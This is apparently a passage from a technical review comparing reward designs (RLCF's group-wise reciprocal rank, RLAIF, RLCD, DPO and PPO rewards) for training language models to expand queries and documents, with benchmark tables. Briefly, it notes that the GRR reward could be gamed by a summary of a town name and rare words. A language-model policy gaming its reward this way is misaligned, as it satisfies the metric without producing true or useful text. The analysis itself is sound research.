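Dong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from contrastive feedback (RLCF). Its reward requires neither human labels nor a judge model. The software picks a document and uses a dense retriever to find the documents most similar to it, making a group of 32. The policy writes a text for each document in the group. The retriever then converts all the texts and documents into vectors and measures how close each text is to each document. The reward for text $o_i$, written for document $d_i$, is the *group-wise reciprocal rank*:

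$$\mathrm{GRR}(o_i)=\frac{10}{\text{number of documents } d_j \text{ in the group with } S(o_i,d_j)\ge S(o_i,d_i)}$$

$S$ is the similarity between two vectors. The denominator counts the text's own document too, so it equals that document's rank. The reward is 10 if the text's own document is the closest of the 32, 5 if it ranks second, 3.3 if third and 0.3 if last. PPO then trains the policy on this reward with the usual KL penalty.

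To see how this differs from a judge's score, suppose a group contains 32 weather reports for various towns and days, all forecasting rain. The policy writes three queries for a report that says Tuesday's rain in Leeds will turn to snow.

| Query | Score from a judge that reads only this report | Rank of this report among the 32 | GRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the rain stop? | 9 | 12 | 0.8 |
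| When will the rain stop in Leeds? | 8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| When will Tuesday's rain in Leeds turn to snow? | 7 | 1 | 10 |

The judge's scores are correct, since the first query is short and natural and the report answers it. But training on those scores would make the vaguest query more likely, while training on GRR would make it less likely.

GRR also takes little compute. The retriever encodes each of the 32 documents and 32 texts once, and the 1,024 comparisons between them are simple multiplications. A judge model would need 1,024 calls to score the same pairs.

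However, the reward doesn't measure whether a text is true or readable. A summary made up of the town's name and a few rare words from the report could earn the full 10, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

### The two forms of AI feedback

Dong and colleagues compared RLCF with ordinary RLAIF and reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), two methods that use a language model's preferences. The paper *RLCD* introduced the second method, which creates preference pairs without asking a model to compare responses. Instead, the model answers one prompt that encourages a good response and another that encourages a bad one. The software labels the first response as better, and the pairs train a reward model as usual.

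The contrasting prompts are meant to make the two responses clearly different. According to *PopAlign* (2024), pairs written by the same model from the same prompt contrast too little, which leads to inaccurate reward models. *RLCD* reports better results than RLAIF on three alignment tasks. In search, one prompt could ask for a specific query and the other for a vague one. But the model would still write both after reading a single document, so it would be no better than a judge at identifying which details distinguish that document from others.

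The policies were Flan-T5 for English and BELLE-7B-2M, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. Both had already learned from examples to follow instructions, so "unaligned" here means instruction-tuned but not trained on preferences.

### RLAIF against unaligned generation

Dong and colleagues introduced Rouge-diff, a measure of how distinctive a summary is. It takes the words that occur in a document but in none of the similar documents, and gives the percentage that the summary contains. If a document has 20 such words and its summary uses 3, the score is 15. The summaries came from two collections of news texts, Gigaword in English and LCSTS in Chinese.

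| Task | Measure | Unaligned | RLAIF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gigaword | Rouge-diff | 11.9 | 18.5 | +6.6 |
| Summaries, LCSTS | Rouge-diff | 22.1 | 22.7 | +0.6 |
| Expansion of short documents | nDCG@10 | 0.292 | 0.291 | −0.001 |
| Expansion of long documents | nDCG@10 | 0.494 | 0.493 | −0.001 |
| Training data for dense retrieval | Retrieval score | 0.219 | 0.222 | +0.003 |

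RLAIF made no practical difference to document expansion. The gain from better training data is also too small to justify the training. RLCF scored 0.245 on the same task, and RLAIF achieved about a ninth of RLCF's improvement over unaligned generation.

The gain on Gigaword is large and a little surprising, since the judge never compared one document with another. A plausible explanation is that the judge preferred summaries with more details, and some of those details happened to be distinctive. Length may also have contributed. Rouge-diff doesn't penalize long summaries, and a summary that copied the whole document would score 100. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, the RLAIF summaries were about a quarter longer than the starting model's, and a similar change here would raise Rouge-diff even if the details were no more carefully chosen.

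Human ratings could have settled this, but annotators compared only RLCF, not RLAIF, with the unaligned model. Dong and colleagues took 200 groups of four similar documents and had both the RLCF policy and the unaligned model summarize them. Annotators read the documents and both sets of summaries, which appeared in no fixed order so that position would not reveal which model wrote which. Asked which set better distinguished the four documents, they favoured RLCF's.

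### Differences between collections

The average effect of RLAIF was −0.001 for both short and long documents. Expansion could have helped short documents more, because they lack more of the words that people search for. Long documents already contain many of those words, and BM25 gives less and less credit for repeating them. RLAIF evidently didn't teach the policy to add the words that short documents lack.

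On FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, expansion with the unaligned model scored 0.215, RLAIF 0.208, RLCD 0.207 and RLCF 0.216. Both forms of AI feedback made the results slightly worse, but RLCF, the reward designed for search, barely improved them. Another possible reason for the lack of improvement is that adding generated queries could help little on this collection, whatever the reward.

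Document similarity should matter more than length, because a vague text does no harm if a collection has only one document on the subject. Dong and colleagues point out that Gigaword has 3.9 million documents and LCSTS has 2.1 million, and that a larger collection usually contains more close matches. This fits the unaligned model's lower Rouge-diff on Gigaword. It might also explain why RLAIF had more room to improve results there, but the two collections also differ in language and in the policy that generated the summaries.

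RLCF showed the opposite pattern in the first version of the paper. It raised Rouge-diff from 22.1 to 33.7 on LCSTS, but only from 11.8 to 14.3 on Gigaword. The settings may have changed between versions, so these figures don't show whether RLCF or RLAIF is better. But they make it doubtful that similarity alone determines how much a method gains.

That first version also gives the most detailed results for training data. The researchers generated queries with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and used them to train dense retrievers, which they tested on eight datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search benchmarks.

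| Dataset | Task | nDCG@10 × 100, unaligned queries | With RLCF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Question answering | 59.0 | 61.0 | 2.0 |
| SciDocs | Citation prediction | 17.0 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Fever | Fact checking | 73.2 | 74.1 | 0.9 |
| SciFact | Fact checking | 71.1 | 71.7 | 0.6 |
| FiQA | Question answering | 33.8 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| NQ | Question answering | 36.3 | 36.6 | 0.3 |
| DBPedia | Entity search | 32.0 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
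| Climate-fever | Fact checking | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |

Fever and Climate-fever search the same collection of Wikipedia articles, but RLCF's gain was nine times as large on Fever. The documents were equally similar to one another in both tests, so the difference must come from the test queries. More distinctive training queries help only if people's searches depend on the same kind of detail.

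Training the retriever on generated queries mattered far more than using RLCF to train the model that wrote them. Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labelled data, averaged 36.3 on the same datasets, about six points below the retriever trained on unaligned queries. RLCF added another 0.8 points. In the revised version, the gain was larger, from 0.219 to 0.245, or 2.6 points on the same scale, possibly because the much lower baseline left more room for improvement.

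Even the small gains could save money, however, because RLCF improved a smaller model's results slightly more than switching to a larger model did. On MS MARCO, a large set of real web queries, a retriever trained on queries generated by the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had a mean reciprocal rank of 22.9 (times 100). Switching to the 11-billion-parameter model raised this to 23.1, while keeping the smaller model and training it with RLCF raised it to 23.3.

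### Weaknesses of the comparison

The policies date from 2022 and 2023, and both policies and judges were weak by current standards. This matters particularly for RLAIF, because Sharma and colleagues found that much of its apparent benefit in chat came from introducing a stronger model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, draws the same conclusion about RLAIF in general. An experiment with a weak judge could therefore show small gains for reasons unrelated to search. A current judge would probably be better at recognizing a query that no real person would type, although it would still lack information about what the other documents contain.

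The training also used only summarization corpora. News texts such as those in Gigaword have little in common with financial forum posts or scientific abstracts, so preferences learned on news may not carry over to them. RLCF had the same limitation, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but RLAIF might do better if it were trained on the documents it will later expand.

One of the two automatic measures for summaries clearly favours RLCF, because RLCF is trained to maximize it. This measure is the reciprocal rank of a document when the retriever uses the document's summary as the query. A lead on it is only weak evidence that the summaries are useful. The other measure, Rouge-diff, counts words and is more independent. The retrieval tests are the fairest, because they use queries that the policy didn't write and relevance labels that weren't used to train it.

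The comparison also lacks a best-of-N baseline, in which the unaligned model would write, for example, ten queries per document and the software would keep the one with the highest GRR. Earlier research on document expansion had already found that removing poor queries improves results. Dong and colleagues scored only one text per document, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, so their scores don't show how much of RLCF's gain such filtering would have delivered.

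### Has AI feedback failed in search?

The experiment is the main support for a much broader claim by Ai and colleagues, who wrote in January 2025 that applying RLHF and RLAIF to the goals particular to search had "been unsuccessful so far". They said a key reason was that the feedback is based on one document at a time, and that teaching a model to write distinctive texts with such feedback is difficult, if not impossible. They cited both Dong and colleagues' paper on the experiment, which Ai co-wrote, and a paper by Yoon and colleagues on training a model on a retriever's preferences in conversational search.

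The claim is fair for document expansion with these early models, since averages of −0.001 on two sets of documents make a hidden benefit unlikely. "Unsuccessful" is also a reasonable description of the 0.003 gain for training data. The Gigaword summaries are a counterexample, at least on Rouge-diff. The experiment provides no evidence about RLHF, which Dong and colleagues left out because human feedback on so many documents would have cost too much.

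The failure is better established than its explanation. RLCF differs from RLAIF both in using a retriever instead of a language model to supply the score and in basing that score on 32 documents instead of one. Either change could have produced the gain. Separating their effects would require testing a retriever's score for a single document or a language model's evaluation of a whole group.

Later work has tested the first of these, with mixed results. In *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a ranking model scored one query and one document at a time. After DPO on these scores, about 50% more of the generated queries passed a check that searching with them still returned their own document. So a score based on one document can make queries more distinctive, provided that it comes from a model trained to rank. But in *Document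 Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, a study of document rewriting, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found that a reward based on a document's rank worked better than one based only on its similarity to the query. Both rewards came from a retriever, so the advantage came from taking the other documents into account.

Both changes therefore seem to help. "Difficult, if not impossible" is too strong for scores based on one document, but Ai and colleagues were right that such scores miss information in the rest of the collection.

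### Later rewards based on ranking

Newer experiments with group-wise rewards show larger gains in document expansion than RLAIF achieved, though none compares against a judge model. They also require labels marking which documents are relevant to which queries, whereas RLCF's main practical advantage is that it needs no such labels.

In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to expand documents and queries. Each training batch is a small collection of queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents. The model writes several expansions of each query and document. The software then picks one version of each document at random, ranks these versions for every query and calculates nDCG. It repeats this with other random choices and rewards each expansion with its average nDCG. Sampling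 is necessary because eight versions each of only ten documents make more than a billion combinations.

This reward triggered GRPO's problem with nearly equal scores. When all the expansions of a text were equally good, random sampling still made their average rewards differ slightly, and GRPO amplified this noise until training failed. The researchers solved this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

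On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, they also trained a model that expanded only the documents:

| Retriever | No expansion | Untrained expansion | Trained expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.372 |
| BGE (dense) | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.373 |

The figures are nDCG@10. With BM25, the training more than doubled the benefit of expansion. With the dense retriever, expansion slightly lowered scores before training and slightly raised them after it. Training one policy to expand both documents and queries worked even better, raising the BM25 score to 0.403, from 0.363 with the untrained model.

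The trained policies also worked on collections they were not trained on. A policy trained on financial questions from FiQA scored 0.744 with BM25 on the scientific claims of SciFact, compared with 0.696 for the untrained model and 0.748 for a policy trained on SciFact itself. This suggests that training on summarization corpora need not have prevented RLAIF from succeeding in Dong and colleagues' experiment, though transferring between two search tasks is easier than transferring from summaries to search.

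Uzan and colleagues let the policy rewrite the whole document. They worked with program code, to which a model can add comments in plain language, and with images of pages, which it turns into text. Their reward is the change in nDCG@5 when one rewritten document replaces its previous version while the rest of the index stays the same. They average this change over each of two sets of queries and add the two averages. The document is relevant to the queries in the first set, so a good rewrite moves it up. It is not relevant to those in the second, so if the rewrite moves it above the relevant documents, nDCG falls and so does the reward. A rewrite stuffed with general terms might raise the first average, but it would lower the second. GRR has no such penalty, because its reward depends only on whether a text retrieves its own document.

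The policies were Qwen3 models with 2 billion parameters for page images and 4 billion for code. This table gives nDCG@5 times 100, averaged over both document types.

| Retriever | Original documents | Untrained rewriting | Trained rewriting | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.7 | 35.5 | 39.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 58.4 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 66.2 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
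| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 59.3 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 64.0 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 1.6 |
| Jina-ColBERT-V2 | 56.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 2.8 |

Training the rewriting model helped with all six retrievers, and by a similar amount with most of them. The benefit of rewriting with an untrained model varied far more, from 1.7 points with OpenAI's larger retriever to 20.9 with BM25. BM25 matches words, and code shares few words with ordinary questions, so a few added comments help it a lot, even when the model is untrained.

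These results also bear on the objection that a developer should imitate a stronger model instead of training on feedback, because imitating either GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably not have helped here. With OpenAI's smaller retriever, rewrites by GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.8 and those by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.8, both below the 64.2 of the small untrained Qwen3 models. Writing well in general is a different skill from writing for a particular retriever, and the policy got information from the retriever's own rankings that neither commercial model had.

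However, the gains depend on good queries for the reward. Uzan and colleagues trained with labelled queries from the same benchmarks and found that synthetic queries helped less. A company without labelled queries can expect a smaller improvement.

Rank-based rewards can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Many rewrites don't change the order of the results, so they all get the same reward. The problem is worst when the reward is 1 if the right document appears among the top results and 0 if it doesn't. In an experiment with book recommendations, *R2QRec* (2026) reports that about 88% of training steps had no learning signal with such a reward. With a reward based on the logarithm of the rank, the share fell to 6.4%. GRR also gives every rank a different reward, but the differences are small near the bottom. A rise from 20th to 10th place adds 0.5 to the reward, while a rise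 from second to first adds 5.

A language model could also supply group-wise feedback. A judge with a long enough context could read a query together with all 32 documents and pick the one the query fits best. The reward would be the probability it gives to the right document. This would take one long call per query instead of 32 short ones. Dong and colleagues found that the language models of their time struggled to give accurate feedback on distinctiveness, but current models handle long inputs much better. Neither Liu, Li and colleagues nor Uzan and colleagues tried such a judge, so their gains show that comparing documents helps, but not whether AI feedback could provide the comparison.

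## Benchmark tests of query expansion, trained and merely prompted

As with document expansion, most trained query expansion systems learn from relevance labels or a retriever's scores, and very few learn from a language model's feedback. But several studies separately measure the gain from adding generated text to a query and the further gain from training the model that writes it.

Adding text to a query often improves retrieval substantially, even when the model that writes the text has not been trained for the task. In *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023), prompts for step-by-step reasoning looked most promising, because the long explanations contained many new keywords. A model trained to expand queries has to outperform this kind of prompting.

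### From two expansions to a training pair

Most of the trained systems use DPO, so they need pairs of better and worse expansions. In *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, Li and Zhou (2026) build these pairs with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 685 billion parameters. For each training query, the model writes two passages of 60–100 words that answer the query, one from a prompt with four worked examples and the other from a prompt with none. The software repeats the query five times, so that the passage doesn't outweigh the user's own words, and adds the passage. It then searches with BM25 and calculates nDCG@10. The passage with the higher score becomes the preferred text of the pair, but only if the two scores differ by at least 0.01.

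Suppose people have labelled one document as relevant to the query "heart attack treatment". These are some possible outcomes:

| Position of the document, expansion A | Position, expansion B | nDCG@10, A and B | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.63 and 0.50 | A preferred |
| 9 | 10 | 0.30 and 0.29 | A preferred |
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 and 0.63 | None |
| 12 | 300 | 0 and 0 | None |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Expansion A is clearly better, but nDCG@10 counts only the top ten results, so the policy learns nothing from the difference.

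When a query has a single relevant document, the scores for any two different positions in the top ten differ by at least 0.012, so a margin of 0.01 removes only ties. Li and Zhou tried four margins from 0.005 to 0.1 and got the best result with 0.01, though all four results were close. Most training queries in MS MARCO have only one labelled passage, so margins of 0.005 and 0.01 should select nearly the same pairs, and the small difference between their results is probably noise.

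### A language model's preferences

*Aligning Language Model with User Search Intent in Query Reformulation*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes RLAIF in the strict sense. A language model generates a dataset of preferences, which is used to train a second model to turn short queries into detailed ones that reflect what the user wants. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the method would considerably improve search.

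For the query "heart attack treatment", a judge asked about the user's intent might well prefer "What treatments do doctors recommend after a heart attack?" to "myocardial infarction thrombolysis stent aspirin". The question better expresses what the user wants, but BM25 would probably find more with the list of terms. Unless the judge is given search results, it has no direct evidence of which words the documents contain.

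*ExpandR* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured a signal that comes partly from a language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 32 passages for each of about 30,000 queries. For one query, "How long does an itin take?" (about a US taxpayer number), a good passage said that the tax authority sends the number within six weeks, while a bad one described how an immigration form is processed.

Each passage receives two rewards. For the *self-consistency reward*, the same language model reads the labelled document and writes a short answer to the query. The retriever's encoder then ranks the 32 passages by their similarity to this answer, and each passage earns one divided by its rank. For the *retriever reward*, the encoder ranks the passages by their similarity to the labelled document itself. A passage that comes first in one ranking and third in the other gets 1 + 1/3. (The survey by Li and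 colleagues describes the retriever reward as the rank of the labelled document in a search, but in the paper neither reward requires a search of the collection.)

The self-consistency reward isn't RLAIF in the strict sense. The language model supplies an answer but never judges which passage is better, and it needs a labelled document to write the answer.

*LLM-QE* (2025), an earlier version of *ExpandR*, better isolates the effect of training the language model because it keeps the retriever fixed, whereas *ExpandR* also trains the retriever on the expansions. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over eight datasets, with Contriever as the retriever.

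| | Fixed retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 38.53 | 46.17 |
| Prompted expansion | 48.70 | 51.52 |
| DPO, self-consistency reward only | 50.27 | 52.92 |
| DPO, retriever reward only | 50.95 | 53.21 |
| DPO, both rewards | 51.60 | 54.25 |

With the fixed retriever, prompting added 10.2 points and preference training added another 2.9. Training with the self-consistency reward alone produced over half of the gain from training. This is encouraging for feedback from language models, although this version depends on labels.

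The self-consistency reward didn't help on every dataset. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, training on it alone lowered the score from 78.6 to 77.2, while training on the retriever reward alone raised it to 82.9. FEVER's queries are claims to check, so a short "answer" may contain little that distinguishes a good passage. However, the retriever reward alone also led to the longest expansions, padded with redundant words related to the labelled document. Adding the self-consistency reward made them much shorter.

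Yao and colleagues also trained the model to write other kinds of expansion. Training raised the score for keywords from 41.65 to 45.69, and for related queries from 43.27 to 47.15. These gains of about four points go against the rough rule derived from the theory, that short, formulaic outputs should gain little. One possible reason is that a single rare word can change a ranking, so short expansions may vary more in usefulness than they appear to. The trained keywords still scored three points below passages from the untrained model, so asking for a passage instead of keywords raised the score more than training did.

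### A reranker's score

A developer without relevance labels can use a reranker to score the search results. In *RaFe*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Qwen-7B to imitate query rewrites from the larger Qwen-max. They then searched with each rewrite, scored the top five results against the *original* query with a publicly available reranker, and used the average as the rewrite's score. A rewrite that changes the subject therefore scores badly, even if its results match the new wording.

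*RaFe* uses AI feedback only in a loose sense, but its method needs no labels for the new queries, so it is one of the more relevant studies for a company without labels.

Mao and colleagues tested the English rewrites with Google Search. The table shows the average percentage of the top five results that contained the correct answer. The feedback training used KTO, which is related to DPO but learns from single texts marked good or bad.

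| Test set | Original query | Prompted Qwen-max | Qwen-7B after SFT | Qwen-7B after SFT and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 27.48 | 25.23 | 24.88 | 28.12 |
| NQ | 32.35 | 29.83 | 30.40 | 32.71 |
| TriviaQA | 50.32 | 48.10 | 47.92 | 51.12 |
| HotpotQA | 17.73 | 15.32 | 16.89 | 18.28 |

Training with feedback raised the fine-tuned model's scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points. But the prompted and fine-tuned models' rewrites both gave worse results than the user's own query, and rewrites from the feedback-trained model beat that query by less than one point. Most of the gain therefore offset losses caused by rewriting. Comparing only with the fine-tuned model would overstate how much the training helped the person searching.

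Rewrites were more useful when used alongside the original query than when they replaced it. In another setup, the system searched with the user's query and two rewrites, then reranked all the results together before a language model answered the question. Feedback training raised the share of correct answers by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the four English test sets.

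Feedback based on known answers didn't do better than reranker feedback. On NQ in this setup, the fine-tuned model led to 51.9% correct answers and reranker feedback to 52.9%. A reward based on how many of the top five results contained the known answer gave only 51.3%, perhaps because a page can contain the right words without answering the question. Mao and colleagues also tried a reward based on whether a language model answered correctly after the search, which gave 52.2%. They call this "LLM feedback", though it comes from checking the model's answers against known ones, not from a judge's opinion. Producing it for 30,000 training examples took 78 hours, compared with about 40 minutes for the reranker.

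### Ranks computed from human labels

In *Aligned Query Expansion* (AQE), Yang, Penha and colleagues (2025) mainly tried to save time. Some earlier systems wrote as many as 50 expansions for every search and had a reranker select the best ones, a form of best-of-N sampling. AQE moves this work into training. The researchers sampled 50 expansions per training query and ranked them by how high each placed a labelled passage in BM25's results. They tried both DPO and fine-tuning on the best expansions alone. The trained model needs only one expansion per search, which cuts the delay by about 70%. They report better retrieval than the baseline expansion models, both on data like that used in training and on other datasets.

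Li and Zhou break down the gains in more detail. Their policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on DeepSeek's passages and then applied DPO to the pairs described above. Three of the test sets, DL19, DL20 and DL21, each have about 50 web queries with thorough relevance labels, and MIRACL-zh has 393 Chinese queries. The scores are nDCG@10 times 100, with BM25 as the retriever.

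| | DL19 | DL20 | DL21 | MIRACL-zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 50.58 | 47.96 | 44.58 | 18.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 61.64 | 54.76 | 51.86 | 33.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 64.05 | 57.97 | 52.71 | 32.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO without SFT | 62.92 | 58.46 | 55.60 | 32.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT and DPO | 65.36 | 59.21 | 56.33 | 33.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 67.41 | 64.17 | 58.15 | 37.77 |

On average, prompting added 10.0 points, SFT another 1.5 and DPO a further 1.8. DPO scored higher than SFT on all four sets, but the gain was statistically significant only on DL21. With so few test queries, a real gain of one point is hard to detect.

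Even the 1.8 points may not come entirely from feedback. DeepSeek wrote both passages in every pair, so DPO also trained the small model further on a much stronger model's text. Sharma and colleagues raised the same problem in their work on chat models. A control with two more rounds of SFT, or with pairs that the policy wrote itself, would have helped separate the effects.

None of these relevance-based rewards is RLAIF in the strict sense. In this study, the large model, DeepSeek, was only prompted and had no training for the task, yet it beat the small trained model by 2 to 5 points on every test set. The trained model was much faster, taking about 0.1 seconds per query on a local GPU, while DeepSeek took almost 5 seconds through its public interface, far too long for most search boxes.

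A trained model can sometimes match a weaker teacher. When Li and Zhou replaced DeepSeek with OLMo-3.1-32B as the teacher, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 66.0 on DL19, slightly above the teacher's 65.2. With 43 queries, the difference is too small to mean much, but a real improvement over the teacher is plausible because the pairs contain information about BM25's rankings that the teacher didn't have when it wrote the passages.

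### Reinforcement learning against a good prompt

In *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) asked whether it is worth training a small model when a larger one can be prompted instead. They compared the two approaches using the same document collections, retrievers and measures.

The trained system was a reproduction of DeepRetrieval, in which Qwen2.5-Instruct reasons about a query and then rewrites it. PPO trains the model with a reward such as nDCG, which is calculated from relevance labels, so this is not RLAIF. In the prompted method, a model wrote a passage that might answer the query, and the system searched with the query and the passage together.

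The trained policies had 3 or 7 billion parameters, while the main prompted model was GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues chose unequal models to bring total computing closer, since training a 7-billion-parameter policy took 16 A100 GPUs and prompting needed no training. These costs are hard to compare, because a developer pays for training once but pays for a larger model on every search. Xu and colleagues also prompted the small models, which provides the most relevant comparison for judging the effect of training.

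On-policy Pseudo-document Query Expansion (OPQE) combines the approaches. It uses the same reinforcement learning, but the policy writes a short Wikipedia-style passage instead of rewriting the query. The search always includes the original query.

| Task and retriever | Original query | 7B model, prompted | 7B model, trained to rewrite | 7B model, OPQE | GPT-4o-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
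| Finding evidence, BM25 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| Finding evidence, E5 (dense) | 79.9 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| General search, BM25 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| General search, Contriever (dense) | 56.0 | 53.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Finding tools, BM25 | 39.9 | – | 39.8 | – | 44.4 |
| Finding tools, Contriever (dense) | 38.8 | – | 37.8 | – | 44.8 |

The evidence scores are the percentage of questions for which the top 20 results contain an answer, averaged over three datasets. The general search scores are nDCG@10 times 100 over eight datasets. The third task is to find the software tools an AI agent needs, and the score is the percentage of the required tools that appear in the top ten results.

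Prompting GPT-4o-mini beat reinforcement learning for query rewriting in four of the six rows and came close in the other two. The open model Qwen3-32B won the same four rows, so the result doesn't depend on one commercial model. For a developer who can afford to run a larger model on every search, prompting is the first thing to try.

At equal size, however, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to rewrite queries beat the same model when it was only prompted, by 1.3 to 3.6 points in all four rows that include both. OPQE beat the prompted model by 2.6 to 4.2 points. The OPQE margin is probably the best estimate of what reinforcement learning adds to written passages, although the OPQE prompt also asks for reasoning first and for a more concise passage.

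With the dense retrievers, much of that gain again came from recovering what the prompted model had lost. For general search with Contriever, the user's own query scored 56.0. The prompted 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 53.9, and OPQE raised it to 58.1, which is 4.2 points above the prompted model but only 2.1 above the original query. In the evidence task with E5, OPQE only returned the score to that of the original query.

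OPQE is arguably better overall than either separate method, but only narrowly. It led on general search with Contriever. With BM25, it tied with GPT-4o-mini on general search but trailed it at finding evidence. With E5, the 3-billion-parameter version of OPQE scored 80.2, only 0.3 points higher than no expansion.

### Why a passage works better than a rewritten query

For the test query "who cooks for the president of the united states", the policy trained to rewrite queries added mentions of the White House and state banquets, which are hardly specific to the cook. The OPQE policy wrote that the chef was Cristeta Comerford, the answer in the test data. A search for her name is far more likely to find the right passage. A policy that writes a passage can include the answer, or something close to it, if the model has learned it.

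With BM25, the average reward at the start of training was also much higher for OPQE, which uses the passage prompt, than for rewriting. This fits the closed form of the optimal policy, in which training shifts probability among texts that the model could already write. Xu and colleagues interpret their results as reinforcement learning adapting an existing ability to a particular retriever, with little sign of a new ability.

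Length is a competing explanation, because with BM25 as the retriever, rewritten queries averaged 62 characters and OPQE passages 130, so the passages contained more words that could match. But length doesn't explain everything, since the prompted Qwen3-32B averaged 627 characters and did no better than OPQE at finding evidence with BM25. Training seems to have removed a lot of filler. These counts leave out the reasoning that the policy writes before its passage, so the user's wait may not shrink nearly as much as the passage length.

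The trained policies failed most clearly at searching for tools. Their reward was the share of queries for which the top ten results contained every required tool. The 3-billion-parameter policy raised this share from 29.4% to 32.3% with BM25, but only from 29.6% to 29.9% with Contriever. GPT-4o-mini reached 35.1% with BM25 and 34.8% with Contriever. The tools in the training collection differed from those in the tests, which may explain part of the failure. Such differences are realistic, since a company's tools and documents change. Xu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each dataset and didn't test how well it worked on the others.

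They suggest replacing the relevance labels with a retriever, a reranker or a judge model, but leave this to later work. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about RLAIF. A judge's score would usually only approximate nDCG, so a gain of 3 or 4 points over the same prompted model looks like a generous guess for RLAIF in this setup. The gain could be larger, though, because in *RaFe* training on a reranker's feedback worked better than training on a crude reward based on known answers.

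### When expansion makes the results worse

Adding words to a query helps a strong retriever less than a weak one and can hurt it more. *InfiniSearch* (2026), citing earlier experiments by Weller and colleagues, says that expansion helps a search find more of the relevant documents, especially with weaker retrievers, but also adds noise that makes it harder to rank the best ones at the top.

Li and Zhou's results fit this well. They repeated their test with BGE, a dense retriever that scored 70.2 on DL19 with the original queries, almost 20 points more than BM25. Expansions from the prompted Qwen3-4B, which had added 11 points with BM25, lowered BGE's score to 66.8. The score rose to 70.0 after SFT and 72.3 after DPO. On DL20, BGE scored 67.7 with the original queries, 65.7 with prompted expansions, 69.8 after SFT and 70.6 after DPO. Training made the expansions helpful instead of harmful,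 but most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek during SFT, not from DPO.

*ExpandR* also helped less with a better retriever. Averaged over 15 datasets, the full system scored 5.8 points higher than a retriever trained on the original queries when both used Contriever, but only 2.4 points higher when both used the stronger E5. Both gains include the effect of training the retriever on expansions, so the preference step accounts for only part of each.

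Expansion can also turn the query into the wrong kind of text. In the Quora dataset, the task is to find another question with the same meaning, so a passage that answers the question looks less like the target than the question itself does. Yao and colleagues tested two well-known prompting methods, Query2Doc and HyDE, with the dense retriever AnchorDR. The methods scored 3.1 and 4.7 on Quora, compared with 83.5 for the original query. Scores this low exaggerate the advantage of a trained system in any average that includes them, and Yao and colleagues also give averages without Quora.

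The damage was far smaller in *LLM-QE*, which averages the expansion's vector with the original query's. With Contriever, prompted passages lowered the Quora score from 83.5 to 81.5, and DPO raised it to 82.5. On CQADupStack, which also tests search for duplicate questions, prompting lowered the score from 28.4 to 24.7, and DPO raised it to 27.8. Preference training recovered much of the loss, but the original query alone still scored higher on both datasets.

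Specialized vocabulary causes a different problem. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on the financial questions of FiQA, GPT-4o-mini's passages lowered the BM25 score from 23.6 to 19.5, while the two policies trained to rewrite queries raised it to 25.6 and 24.7. The researchers think the training taught the policies useful financial terms. It may also have taught them to write less. Their rewrites were much shorter, and every irrelevant word in a long passage can match the wrong document.

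Some of the apparent harm comes from missing labels. MS MARCO, DL19 and DL20 use the same collection of passages, but assessors labelled far more passages per query in DL19 and DL20. The scores with BM25 are strikingly different:

| | MS MARCO | DL19 | DL20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 22.8 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| 7B model, prompted | 19.1 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| 7B model, trained to rewrite | 24.1 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
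| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 21.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

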